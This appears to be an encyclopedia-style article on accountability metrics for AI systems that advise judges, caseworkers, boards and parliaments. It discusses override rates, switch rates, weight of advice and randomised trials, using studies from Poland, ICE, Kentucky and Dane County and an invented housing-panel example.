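# Accountability metrics for AI systems in advisory and deliberative roles

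## What it means to hold an AI adviser to account

Accountability metrics for AI advisers measure what an AI system contributed to a decision that people formally make. Judges, caseworkers, parliaments and company boards now work with AI-generated scores, recommendations, summaries and arguments, and on at least one board an AI has a vote. Outsiders usually see the decision but very little of what went into it. The metrics are meant to help them work out how much the AI affected the decision and whether its part did good or harm. Whether a metric does this depends on how one defines accountability.

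### An actor, a forum and consequences

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, traces it to 1085, when William I required England's property holders to provide a count of what they owned. Today, authorities answer to citizens instead. Bovens complains that the word has become too broad for research, because writers use it for transparency, fairness, efficiency, responsiveness and good conduct in general. These have no common scale, so it is very hard to establish whether a particular official is accountable.

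He therefore defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A minister before parliament fits this definition, as does an agency before an audit office. The forum need not be the actor's superior. Officials answer to courts, for example, although courts do not manage them.

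Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting, explaining and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who include possible sanctions in the definition, since without them the actor is merely passing on information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still be very effective at getting people redress, and because a ruined reputation or a blocked decision also counts. The consequences only have to be possible, so a forum that looks into a case and approves of what it finds has still held the actor to account.

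Neither publishing documents nor consulting the public meets this definition. Published documents give a forum material, but do not guarantee that any forum will examine it. Consultation gathers views before a decision, whereas an account is given afterwards.

### Why an AI adviser fits badly

The definition is hard to apply when the actor is an AI system. The system can produce an explanation on request, but that explanation is generated afterwards and may not describe what led to the original recommendation. The system may also no longer be available when someone asks. One parliament's staff had to find and test a replacement at short notice after the provider switched off the model the parliament relied on, according to *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), the Inter-Parliamentary Union's summary of a meeting it held in Rome.

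Imposing consequences on an AI adviser is harder still. In Birchall's *Bots in the boardroom* (2026), Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ says, "A bot cannot be held personally responsible in law." A customer can restrict a model or cancel the contract, and a vendor can retrain the model. Any of these may improve later advice, but the burden falls on the vendor and the customer because the model has no career or savings to lose.

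People have to give the account, but they can blame the AI. A panel can say that it followed the best advice available, and the vendor can say that it only supplied advice. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that policymakers may confuse human presence with human judgement. A reviewer remains formally responsible while time pressure and productivity targets encourage them to accept the AI's advice. Spatola, a social psychologist, reports from his own research that people relied more over time on tools that gave direct answers than on tools that supported deliberation, and that this reliance left them less able to spot even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no effect sizes, so it supports the concern but does not show how large the problem is.

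*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) gives a formal version of the same difficulty. It defines an agent as responsible for a harm if, at some point before the harm occurred, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A procedure has a "responsibility gap" if it can end in a harm for which nobody is responsible in this sense.

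In one example, three factories share three lakes. Factory 1 can dump its waste in lake A or B, factory 2 in B or C, and factory 3 in A or C. Two loads in one lake kill the fish there. The factories choose in turn. If factory 1 picks A and factory 2 picks C, factory 3 kills the fish in one of those lakes whatever it does. Factory 2 could not have guaranteed the fish's survival by picking B, because factory 3 could still have dumped in A. The fish die, but no single factory could have ensured that they lived. This gap closes if factories 2 and 3 have one owner, who can always send the remaining two loads to the two clean lakes.

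By this test, a panel with the final say over an AI's recommendations leaves no gap, provided it could always have rejected the advice and decided correctly. This is a reasonable argument for keeping people in charge, but it assumes that the person choosing can foresee the result of each choice. A caseworker with two minutes per file can reject a wrong recommendation but may be unable to tell that it is wrong. Voting boards have a different problem that predates AI. When a motion passes by three votes, no single member could have stopped it by switching their vote. Giving an AI one of the seats adds a member that cannot face consequences to a body whose members already had little individual responsibility.

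The usual political answer is to declare that people remain responsible. In November 2026, the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution stating that AI should not replace human political responsibility (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). Such a declaration helps settle who must answer, but the forum still has to find out what the AI did, and how hard that is depends on the AI's job.

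### From score to vote

In an advisory role, the AI gives a score, recommendation or argument, and people make the decision. In a deliberative role, it takes part in a group's discussion by arguing, summarising, mediating or voting. One can order the jobs in these two roles by how much the AI takes part in the decision.

Some AI advisers only supply a score. Judges in many US courts see the Public Safety Assessment, a fixed points formula that rates on a six-point scale how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, and then decide on release themselves. Someone has to define what a score of four implies for that decision before anyone can say that a judge departed from it.

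A recommendation is a specific answer, so it can be compared with the decision that follows. For example, Britain's Home Office has given immigration officials a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends action on individual cases. Anyone who has both the tool's log and the officials' decisions can make this comparison.

The next role is the summariser or mediator. McEnteggart says that in boardrooms AI for now mostly summarises papers and tidies up minutes, though some boards have reportedly used it to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts group statements for people who disagree, also has this role. A summary influences readers through what it puts first and what it leaves out, rather than through a recommendation they can accept or reject. A director who reads only the summary cannot know what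 it left out.

An AI that takes part in deliberation as a participant makes arguments. Birchall reports that a director at one company that makes many acquisitions asks the AI to make the case against every deal, and that a chief executive elsewhere has it play an activist investor. Pippa Begg, whose company Board Intelligence builds AI software for boards, expects that such systems could eventually interrupt a meeting to disagree, but she calls giving one a formal legal vote "a dangerous leap".

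SKAI, which sits on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, is a current example of the voting member at the far end of the scale. Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers knows of other boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but describes the practice as very uncommon. The POPVOX Foundation, an American non-profit that works on legislatures, proposes to rule it out for parliaments. As Rey (2026) explains in *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, only humans would vote, sign and authenticate the official record, while AI could assist more with drafting and monitoring.

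An AI's part in a decision is easier to see at some points on this scale than at others, with no steady trend. Recommendations and votes can leave a record that an auditor can compare with the outcome. Summaries and arguments influence people before they have settled on a position, so the AI's contribution is mixed up with everything else they read and heard.

### How widely boards and parliaments use AI

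Most of the known use in boardrooms falls in the middle of the scale. *AI: Growth in Directors' Use Outpacing Governance* (Morrison, 2026) reports a survey of 104 directors of US public companies, in which 82% said they had used generative AI for board work in the past six months, up from 66% in September 2025. Of the directors surveyed, 54% said their company had no policy on directors' use, and 6% reported a formal policy specific to the board. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* adds that about 30% had used AI to summarise board papers and about 45% to prepare for discussions or to benchmark competitors. The sample is small, and one of the survey's two sponsors, Diligent, sells AI software to boards.

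*AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, a larger survey from early 2026 by the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), reports similar findings. Three in four Norwegian board members use AI in some form, though the largest group (38%) uses it only occasionally. Members use it much more for drafting messages (43%) and reading ahead or summarising (40%) than for risk assessment (20%) or scenario planning (19%). Members of every type are uncomfortable with AI as a decision-maker. The school recruited respondents partly through a board-software company and LinkedIn groups, which may have attracted keener users.

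The share is higher among parliaments, 88% of which reported some use of AI in preliminary figures that the IPU presented in Rome. Officials from 23 parliaments at that meeting described much of this use as informal, undeclared and ungoverned, with staff and members working through personal accounts and some members buying tools with their parliamentary allowances. In the British and Swedish parliaments, as many as 15% of speeches contained text written by AI, and voters did not know, according to research described in Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026).

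The IPU's final survey, published in November 2026, covers 118 chambers in 89 countries. Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, quotes its finding that accountability for AI in parliaments "remains largely unaddressed". She objects that the survey report places responsibility mostly with staff and does not address whether elected members should answer for how their parliament uses AI.

### Counts and valid measures

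In spring 2026, Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance put a similar question to corporate secretaries, in-house lawyers and other people who run boards' affairs. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of them at public companies did not know whether their directors had used AI for meetings, and that the share was 85% at mid-sized companies. This is consistent with the 82% of directors who said they had used it, because directors know about their own use and the company secretary generally doesn't. Treating the secretaries' answers as a measure of adoption would therefore badly underestimate it.

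A count is a valid measure of something when it rises and falls with that thing for the reason claimed. Counts can leave out part of what matters. The 88% figure for parliaments, for instance, gives equal weight to a chamber that uses AI to transcribe debates and one that uses it to draft amendments. Counts can also include things they weren't meant to measure. AI-written text in a speech may come from a member who wanted smoother sentences or from one who let the AI choose the argument, and only the second has handed over any judgement. Counts can also become misleading once they are targets. If a ministry starts to track how often its caseworkers disagree with the AI, they can improve the number by disagreeing more often on cases where little is at stake, without scrutinising the AI's advice any more closely.

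The only real way to check whether a count is valid is to compare it with independent evidence of what it is meant to measure. An invented housing panel illustrates this, and its figures are used in the examples from here on. The panel decides 1,000 housing applications, and an AI system recommends granting or refusing each one.

Invented example: a housing panel and its AI adviser

| What happened | Cases | What must exist before an outsider can learn it |
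|---|---|---|
| The panel decided applications | 1,000 | Published totals |
| The AI advised a grant | 400 | A log of the AI's advice |
| The AI advised a refusal | 600 | A log of the AI's advice |
| The panel refused where the AI advised a grant | 20 | The log, matched case by case with the decisions |
| The panel granted where the AI advised a refusal | 60 | The log, matched case by case with the decisions |
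| The panel's pre-advice position differed from the AI's advice | 150 | A note of the panel's view from before it saw the advice |
| In those 150 cases, the panel moved to the AI's answer | 70 | The earlier note and the final decision |
| In those 150 cases, the panel held its own position | 80 | The earlier note and the final decision |
| A blind review found the AI's advice to grant wrong | 60 | A later review of the files |
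| A blind review found the AI's advice to refuse wrong | 100 | A later review of the files |

An override is a final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation. The panel made 80 overrides, 20 against advice to grant and 60 against advice to refuse, so it granted 440 applications (400 less 20, plus 60) and refused 560. The pre-advice position is what the panel would have decided, recorded before it saw the AI's advice. In 850 cases that position matched the advice, and the panel kept to it. The overrides are therefore exactly the cases in which the panel disagreed with the advice beforehand and did not change its mind. In the later blind review, reviewers who know neither the AI's advice nor the panel's decision go through the files again. Their conclusions are treated as correct, and by that standard the AI was wrong 160 times.

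The panel's 80 overrides do not, on their own, show how well it checks its adviser. If every override fell on a wrong recommendation, the panel caught half of the AI's 160 errors, and 80 wrong decisions remain. If every override fell on a correct recommendation, the panel let all 160 errors through and added 80 of its own, which makes 240 wrong decisions, three times as many. Finding out which happened requires matching each override with the independent review of that case.

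An outsider seldom gets that far. An applicant receives a letter about one case. A journalist may find the published totals, 440 grants and 560 refusals, which don't show the AI's involvement. An outside auditor is a person or body that examines the AI's contribution and is independent of both the vendor and the deciding body. The auditor would need the material in the table's right-hand column, much of which may never have existed, since few panels have a reason to write down their view before they open the AI's advice. On boards, even the log of the AI's output may be in a director's private account. Of the Norwegian board members who use AI, 40% use free tiers, and only 6% of the public companies in Deloitte's survey monitor or audit devices and accounts for unapproved tools.

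Chile's Chamber of Deputies has gone further than most. Rey reports that it requires a colour-coded declaration of AI involvement on every institutional document and bars anyone from citing a fully automated document as an official source. If the housing panel put such a declaration on all 1,000 of its letters, applicants would know that an AI had advised on their cases, but not whether the panel had disagreed with it.

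## Override rates: what they count and what they hide

The override rate is the share of an AI's recommendations that people override. It is one of the easiest measures to produce, because an organisation needs only a log of the advice and a list of the decisions, and doesn't have to know whether either was right. The invented housing panel overrode 80 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 8%. That figure depends on the denominator and on what counts as a departure from the advice. Even a carefully defined rate doesn't show why people followed or rejected the advice.

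### One set of overrides, several rates

The panel's 80 overrides can produce anything from 3.6% to 53%.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the panel depart from the advice? | 80 of 1,000 recommendations | 8% |
| How often did it depart from advice to grant? | 20 of 400 recommendations | 5% |
| How often did it depart from advice to refuse? | 60 of 600 recommendations | 10% |
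| How many of its refusals went against the advice? | 20 of 560 refusals | 3.6% |
| How many of its grants went against the advice? | 60 of 440 grants | 13.6% |
| Where it disagreed beforehand, how often did it hold its position? | 80 of 150 disagreements | 53% |

Strictly, an override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations, so only the 8%, 5% and 10% figures are override rates. A housing office that wanted to look vigilant could still quote the 53% figure without saying anything false.

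Some cases have no recommendation to override. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk-assessment tool to help officers decide whether to detain or release people. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* cites a 2015 government review of the tool's first year. In nearly 20% of cases the tool could not recommend either option, and officers overrode nearly 22% of the decisions it did make. Those overrides were about 18% of all cases.

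Override rates can vary greatly with the direction of the advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied US bail hearings in which an algorithm recommended detaining or releasing the defendant. They report an override rate of 23% across 38,953 cases and 55 judges. However, the judges released 67% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained only 12% of those it recommended releasing. The overall rate is closer to the lower figure because four in five recommendations were to release (0.2 × 67% + 0.8 × 12% = 23%). If the algorithm had recommended detention twice as often and the judges had overridden each type of recommendation at the same rate as before, the overall rate would have risen to 34%.

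The override rate also depends on how partial departures are counted. Suppose the housing AI recommends permanent tenancies, but in 50 of the cases where the panel followed its advice to grant a tenancy, the panel granted one for only a year. Counting these cases as overrides raises the rate from 8% to 13%, and counting each as half an override gives 10.5%. An auditor can defend any of these rules, but should choose one before seeing the results.

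In Kentucky, the override rate can depend heavily on what counts as release. The default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores is release without money bail. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the median judge did this for only 37% of such defendants, overriding the default about two-thirds of the time. Angelova and colleagues count anyone who left jail before their case ended as released, even if they had to pay. About 67% of Kentucky's low- and moderate-risk defendants got out before trial, so by this definition judges overrode the default in about a third of cases. The comparison is rough because the first figure describes the median judge and the second covers all defendants.

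### From under 1% to two-thirds

The lowest well-documented rate comes from Poland. In 2014 its job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 questions. The profile determined what help someone could apply for, and people in the third profile, about a third of the total, could get very little. Counsellors had the final say. According to ministry figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, they changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once.

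AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* attributes the low rate to two causes. Counsellors mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In 2014, job centres had on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average profiling interview that December took 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 more than two-thirds took four minutes or less. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type in a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it registered all such changes.

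US judges depart from advice far more often. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on risk assessment in criminal courts. In the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, judges overrode its recommendations about 30% of the time. Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, and its influence on judges fell over time. The American Constitution Society found that Virginia's judges diverted 34% of eligible offenders from prison before statewide adoption and 33% after. Kentucky's judges also adjusted to their tool at first, then gradually returned to their earlier practice, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

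The tools and definitions differ too much for a ranking of override rates, but the gap between Polish counsellors and American judges probably has a lot to do with their jobs. Judges are independent and expect to use discretion, while a counsellor with people waiting and a supervisor who can look up every change has good reasons to accept the computer's answer.

### What the same number can mean

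A low override rate can mean that the AI is rarely wrong, or that reviewers approve nearly all its advice whether or not it is right. The AI's error rate helps to distinguish the two. A perfect reviewer would override the AI as often as it was wrong, which in the housing example is 16% of the time, twice the panel's rate of 8%. If the AI had been wrong in only 20 cases, at least 60 of the panel's 80 overrides would have been mistakes. Without an estimate of the error rate, a reader can't tell whether 8% is far too low or far too high.

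By the same reasoning, Poland's 0.58% override rate would have been appropriate only if the software was wrong about once in 170 cases. Few people who worked with it seem to have thought it was that accurate. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective. The government decided to scrap it after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the rules on what data it used were unconstitutional.

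Counsellors did, however, sometimes shape the recommendation before it appeared. The software's list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness, so counsellors had to choose something else, such as "too much competition" or poor job-seeking skills. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) confirms that staff who were critical of the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it. The software recorded these cases as agreement, so an override rate misses any judgement that people exercise while entering the data.

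An override rate can also fall because the advice has moved towards what the reviewers already wanted. Vice reports that ICE's override rate dropped from nearly 22% to 7.6% after the agency changed the algorithm in 2014. ICE went further in 2017. According to *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020), officers began to depart from the tool's recommendations in February, shortly after the change of president, and ICE altered the tool in June to match, so that it never recommended release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that this change cut releases from around 10% to around 5% of decisions. Officers could no longer override advice to release anyone, so this kind of disagreement vanished from the statistics while detention became more common.

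High override rates are just as ambiguous. A judge who often rejects the advice may be catching errors or acting on prejudice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better. The judge may also have a different aim. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that sentencing usually involves retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of reoffending, and a risk tool covers only the last, so a judge can accept its prediction and still reject its recommendation.

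### Green's case against relying on overrides

Many laws nevertheless treat the possibility of an override as the main safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". All of them rely on people to catch the algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that the evidence mostly shows people can't do this.

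Green considers two reasons for wanting overrides. The first is that policymakers may not trust the algorithm to be accurate or fair. But people are bad at telling its good predictions from its bad ones, so their overrides tend to make decisions worse. The second is that the algorithm may leave out something important. But people who see a risk score tend to give risk more weight than they otherwise would, so they don't reliably correct for the omission. In both cases, Green thinks the agency should fix the algorithm or stop using it.

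Green's second criticism is that oversight policies make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can advertise an algorithm's accuracy, then point to the human reviewer when someone complains. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The vendors and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the blame fell on the people with the least control over the technology and not on those who chose to buy and sell it.

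Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk tools, and say that the declining influence of Virginia's scores should ease fears of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice. They answer the worry about rubber-stamping in courts, but not Green's complaint that judges override often and badly. Their evidence also has little bearing on clerks, who, like the ICE officers Hausman describes, lack the prestige and independence of judges.

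A better reply is that reviewers differ in how well they override. A tenth of the bail judges beat the algorithm, and Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. An agency that knew which reviewers overrode well, and why, could give them more of the difficult cases or train others to do the same.

Green accepts that better design might help but calls it an open question how much. One promising option is to ask reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the advice. This reduces over-reliance, though people prefer and trust designs that don't require it, as *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes. Green doubts that training and design can solve the problem completely. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.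 *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that oversight erodes the skills it requires, especially for the rare cases in which people need them most.

Green's argument is convincing as a criticism of laws under which a right to override counts as proof of protection. It is weaker as a general claim about human ability, because much of the evidence comes from experiments with lay people and from US courts. His own proposal also depends on measurement, since an agency would have to publish evidence that its form of human oversight works, and let the public review it, before adopting an algorithm. An override rate alone would not be sufficient evidence.

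### When someone watches the rate

Some regulators have given agencies a reason to raise their override rates. Green reports that the EU's former data protection working party and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) have warned in guidance that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The guidance is meant to discourage rubber-stamping, but people can also satisfy such a rule by disagreeing without justification.

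This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. Suppose the housing panel's managers demand an override rate of 12%, and the panel picks the 40 extra overrides it needs at random from the 920 cases in which it had followed the advice. Even if all 160 of the AI's errors were still among those cases, only about 7 of the 40 changes would correct an error. The other roughly 33 would turn a right decision into a wrong one, so the panel would reach its target but make worse decisions overall.

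Scrutiny can also push the rate down. Angelova and colleagues compared judges who faced competitive partisan elections in 2017 with judges who did not. Just before the vote, those up for re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, changed little, so the added caution had little benefit to public safety. A supervisor who tracked only the override rate might have mistaken these few months of caution for growing trust in the tool.

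These judges had no target to meet, so the study shows how public attention changes behaviour rather than how people game a metric. Only 17 of the 55 judges faced re-election. Still, the finding fits Albright's argument that algorithmic advice protects judges, because a mistake harms them less when they followed the recommendation. A judge who releases someone against advice to detain lacks that protection, which matters most shortly before an election.

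### Better evidence than a single rate

The simplest improvement is to split the rate by direction of advice, reviewer and period. Suppose four housing officers each handled 250 of the 1,000 cases, and one made 50 overrides while the others made 10 each. The overall rate is still 8%, but one officer's rate is 20% and the others' is 4%. Either the first officer gets harder cases, or the four are applying different standards, and an auditor can find out which by reading their files.

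Override rates from small batches can mislead. A reviewer who overrides 8% of recommendations on average has about a 19% chance of overriding none in a batch of 20, so one week without overrides proves nothing. Comparisons over time also need a record of every change to the AI. Without one, an outsider reading ICE's figures could mistake the effect of a new version of the tool for a change in the officers' behavior.

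Review time is mainly useful for identifying reviews that were probably too short to be careful. When a Polish interview lasted four minutes, for example, a counsellor had at most 15 seconds per question if the software required an answer to every one. A long review time is much weaker evidence of care, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking rejection rates together with the reasons for rejection and the time people spend. It adds that a high correction rate does not in itself mean good oversight, so someone also has to review individual cases.

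Requiring reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one can distort the override rate. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool has this requirement, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office replied, in evidence quoted in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject one when the action is inappropriate. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because staff still have to enter it in another system. Having no targets avoids one source of distortion, but rejecting a recommendation is still more work than accepting it.

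Requiring reviewers to give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for overriding it would make the effort more equal. It would also add paperwork, and busy reviewers might paste the same sentence into every acceptance. A requirement to name the fact in the file that best supports the decision would be harder to meet without reading the file. An agency short of time could require this for a random sample of acceptances and still learn something about the rest.

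Unlike these changes, a planted-error test shows directly whether reviewers notice errors. It inserts known wrong recommendations among the real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch publication from the EU's data protection supervisor, defines effective oversight as requiring human involvement to have a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and the test would suit that definition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using known-wrong cases in training too, and says that overriding should not harm the careers of staff whose managers measure throughput.

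Suppose an auditor gives the housing panel 40 wrong recommendations and 40 correct ones, all based on closed cases with the identifying details changed. The panel rejects 12 of the wrong ones (30%) and 2 of the correct ones (5%). It can tell them apart to some extent, but it misses most of the errors. The correct recommendations are essential because, without them, a panel that rejected everything would get a perfect score. With only 40 wrong recommendations, the 30% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the test could not reliably distinguish this panel from one that catches 40%.

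The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real ones. If they are too obvious, the panel will seem better at catching errors than it is, and reviewers who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual. The method works best where the right answer is clear. An auditor can plant a miscalculated income and know that the recommendation is wrong, but careful reviewers may disagree about whether a family's need for housing is urgent.

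## How far the advice changed the decision

The housing panel's final decisions matched the AI's advice in 920 of 1,000 cases. The panel already held the same view in 850 of those cases, so the advice can have changed at most 70 decisions. Treating the 92% agreement rate as a measure of influence would therefore hold the AI responsible for hundreds of decisions that the panel would have made anyway.

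Medical experiments show that how often clinicians agree with an AI can differ greatly from how often it changes their decisions. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, analyses four studies in which 330 clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The final diagnoses agreed with the AI 71% of the time for radiologists reading knee scans and 72% of the time for orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays. But the radiologists switched to the AI's answer in only 3% of cases, against 19% for the orthopaedists. The 19% is a rough figure because the study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

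### Switch rate and weight of advice

The switch rate measures how often people adopt the AI's answer when it differs from their position before the advice. The housing panel did so in 70 of its 150 disagreements with the AI, or 47%. The rate excludes the other 850 cases, in which the panel already agreed with the AI. The advice may still have made the panel more confident in those cases, which Campagner and colleagues also regard as a form of influence, but the switch rate doesn't measure that.

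Researchers calculate the rate differently. Some divide by the total number of recommendations, which gives 7% instead of 47% for the housing panel. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a laboratory study in which people changed their prediction in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Even 7% could reflect a lot of influence if people rarely disagreed with the algorithm to begin with.

For numerical judgements there is an older measure, the weight of advice:

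weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a panel member would give an applicant 40 priority points, the AI recommends 60, and the member settles on 45. The weight of advice is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.25, so the member moved a quarter of the way to the AI's recommendation. A weight of 0 means the member ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it in full. If the member had gone down to 35, the weight would be −0.25. Some versions of the formula drop the minus sign, and so count a move away from the advice as a move towards it.

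The measure is undefined when the initial judgement equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. A member who starts at 59, sees a recommendation of 60 and ends at 62 gets a weight of 3. Averages can mislead, since a mean of 0.5 could describe a panel that always moves halfway towards the AI's recommendation or one that adopts half of its recommendations and ignores the rest. For yes-or-no decisions, coded as 1 and 0, the average weight across all disagreements is the switch rate.

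Campagner and colleagues propose an "influence index" that compares people's agreement with the AI before and after they see its advice, and corrects for agreement expected by chance. The housing AI recommends a grant in 40% of cases. If the panel grants 44% of applications both before and after seeing the advice, the panel and the AI would agree 51.2% of the time if their decisions were independent (0.40 × 0.44 + 0.60 × 0.56). Agreement rose from 85% to 92%, which is 7 of the 48.8 percentage points between chance and full agreement, so the index is about 0.14. The orthopaedists scored 0.27 on this index and the radiologists about zero.

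### What recording a first opinion changes

All these measures require a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Without one, a decision that the AI changed looks the same as a decision that already matched its advice. Asking people afterwards is a poor substitute, because they may not remember what they thought or may not want to admit that a computer changed their mind. The software should therefore hide the advice until the user has saved a first answer.

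However, writing down an answer can change what people do next, because they have to think about the case on their own and then have a position to defend. Asking for a preliminary decision reduces over-reliance on AI, as noted in the discussion of overrides. That may improve the decisions, but it means that a switch rate measured this way probably understates the AI's influence in ordinary work.

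An auditor can estimate the size of this effect. Suppose the housing panel skips the first answer in 500 of its next 1,000 cases, chosen at random. If its decisions match the advice in 96% of those cases and 92% of the others, recording a first answer reduced agreement by about 4 percentage points.

People also change their minds because they look at a case twice. In the X-ray study, doctors changed their diagnosis in 24% of cases and moved to the AI's answer in 19%. In the other 5%, they had agreed with the AI at first and then moved away from it. Some of the switches towards the AI may also have come from the second look. An auditor could measure this effect by asking people to reconsider some cases without showing them any advice.

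### Withholding advice at random

A randomised trial measures influence without asking anyone for an initial opinion. The AI produces advice for every case, but the decision-makers see it in only a random half. Suppose the housing panel's decisions match the advice in 92% of the 500 cases where it sees the advice and 85% of the 500 where it doesn't. Seeing the advice then raised agreement by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 4. Since the panel would otherwise have disagreed 15% of the time, this implies a switch rate of 7/15, or 47%, as before. But the trial can't show which 35 or so decisions changed, so it is of little use to an applicant who wants to know whether the advice changed the decision in her own case.

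Comparing decisions made before and after a tool was introduced is easier but less reliable, because other things change over the same period. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment where courts used risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a points formula for rating defendants' pretrial risk. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) that a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, so prosecutors could not manipulate who got which number. The judge received a printout with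 the scores, a recommendation on whether to require cash bail, and the criminal history used to produce them.

The published analyses cover the first cases of 1,891 people, about 40% of all the cases in the trial. Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The judge released 705 people without cash bail in each half of the trial. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report no significant change in the accuracy of the decisions, but their counts show that the judge did not ignore the advice.

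| | Judge did not see the advice (943 cases) | Judge saw the advice (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge required cash bail where the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge required cash bail where the tool recommended release without it | 14.9% | 11.4% |

When the judge didn't see the tool's advice, the judge's decisions matched it in 70% of cases. Seeing the advice raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10. If the advice never pushed the judge away from what the tool recommended, it changed the decision in about 19% of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed (5.6 out of 30.1). The judge became harsher where the tool recommended cash bail and more lenient where it didn't, and these shifts cancelled out in the totals.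 Each shift is uncertain on its own, but together they show why an auditor shouldn't conclude from an unchanged total that the advice had no influence.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the trial's override rate at about 30%, but these counts also show that this is how often the judge disagreed with advice the court had withheld. When the judge saw the advice, he or she disagreed with it 24.5% of the time.

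The trial may understate the tool's influence. A judge who sees the assessment in every second case could learn how it works and apply the same reasoning to the others, making the two groups of cases more alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume this didn't happen, and use only each person's first case to make the assumption more plausible. The trial may also overstate the effect of the recommendation itself, because the printout also gave the judge scores and details of the person's criminal history.

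### Kentucky's recommendations

A change in Kentucky's law makes it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Throughout this period, court officers could tell judges by phone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state began to recommend release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but the risk scores stayed the same.

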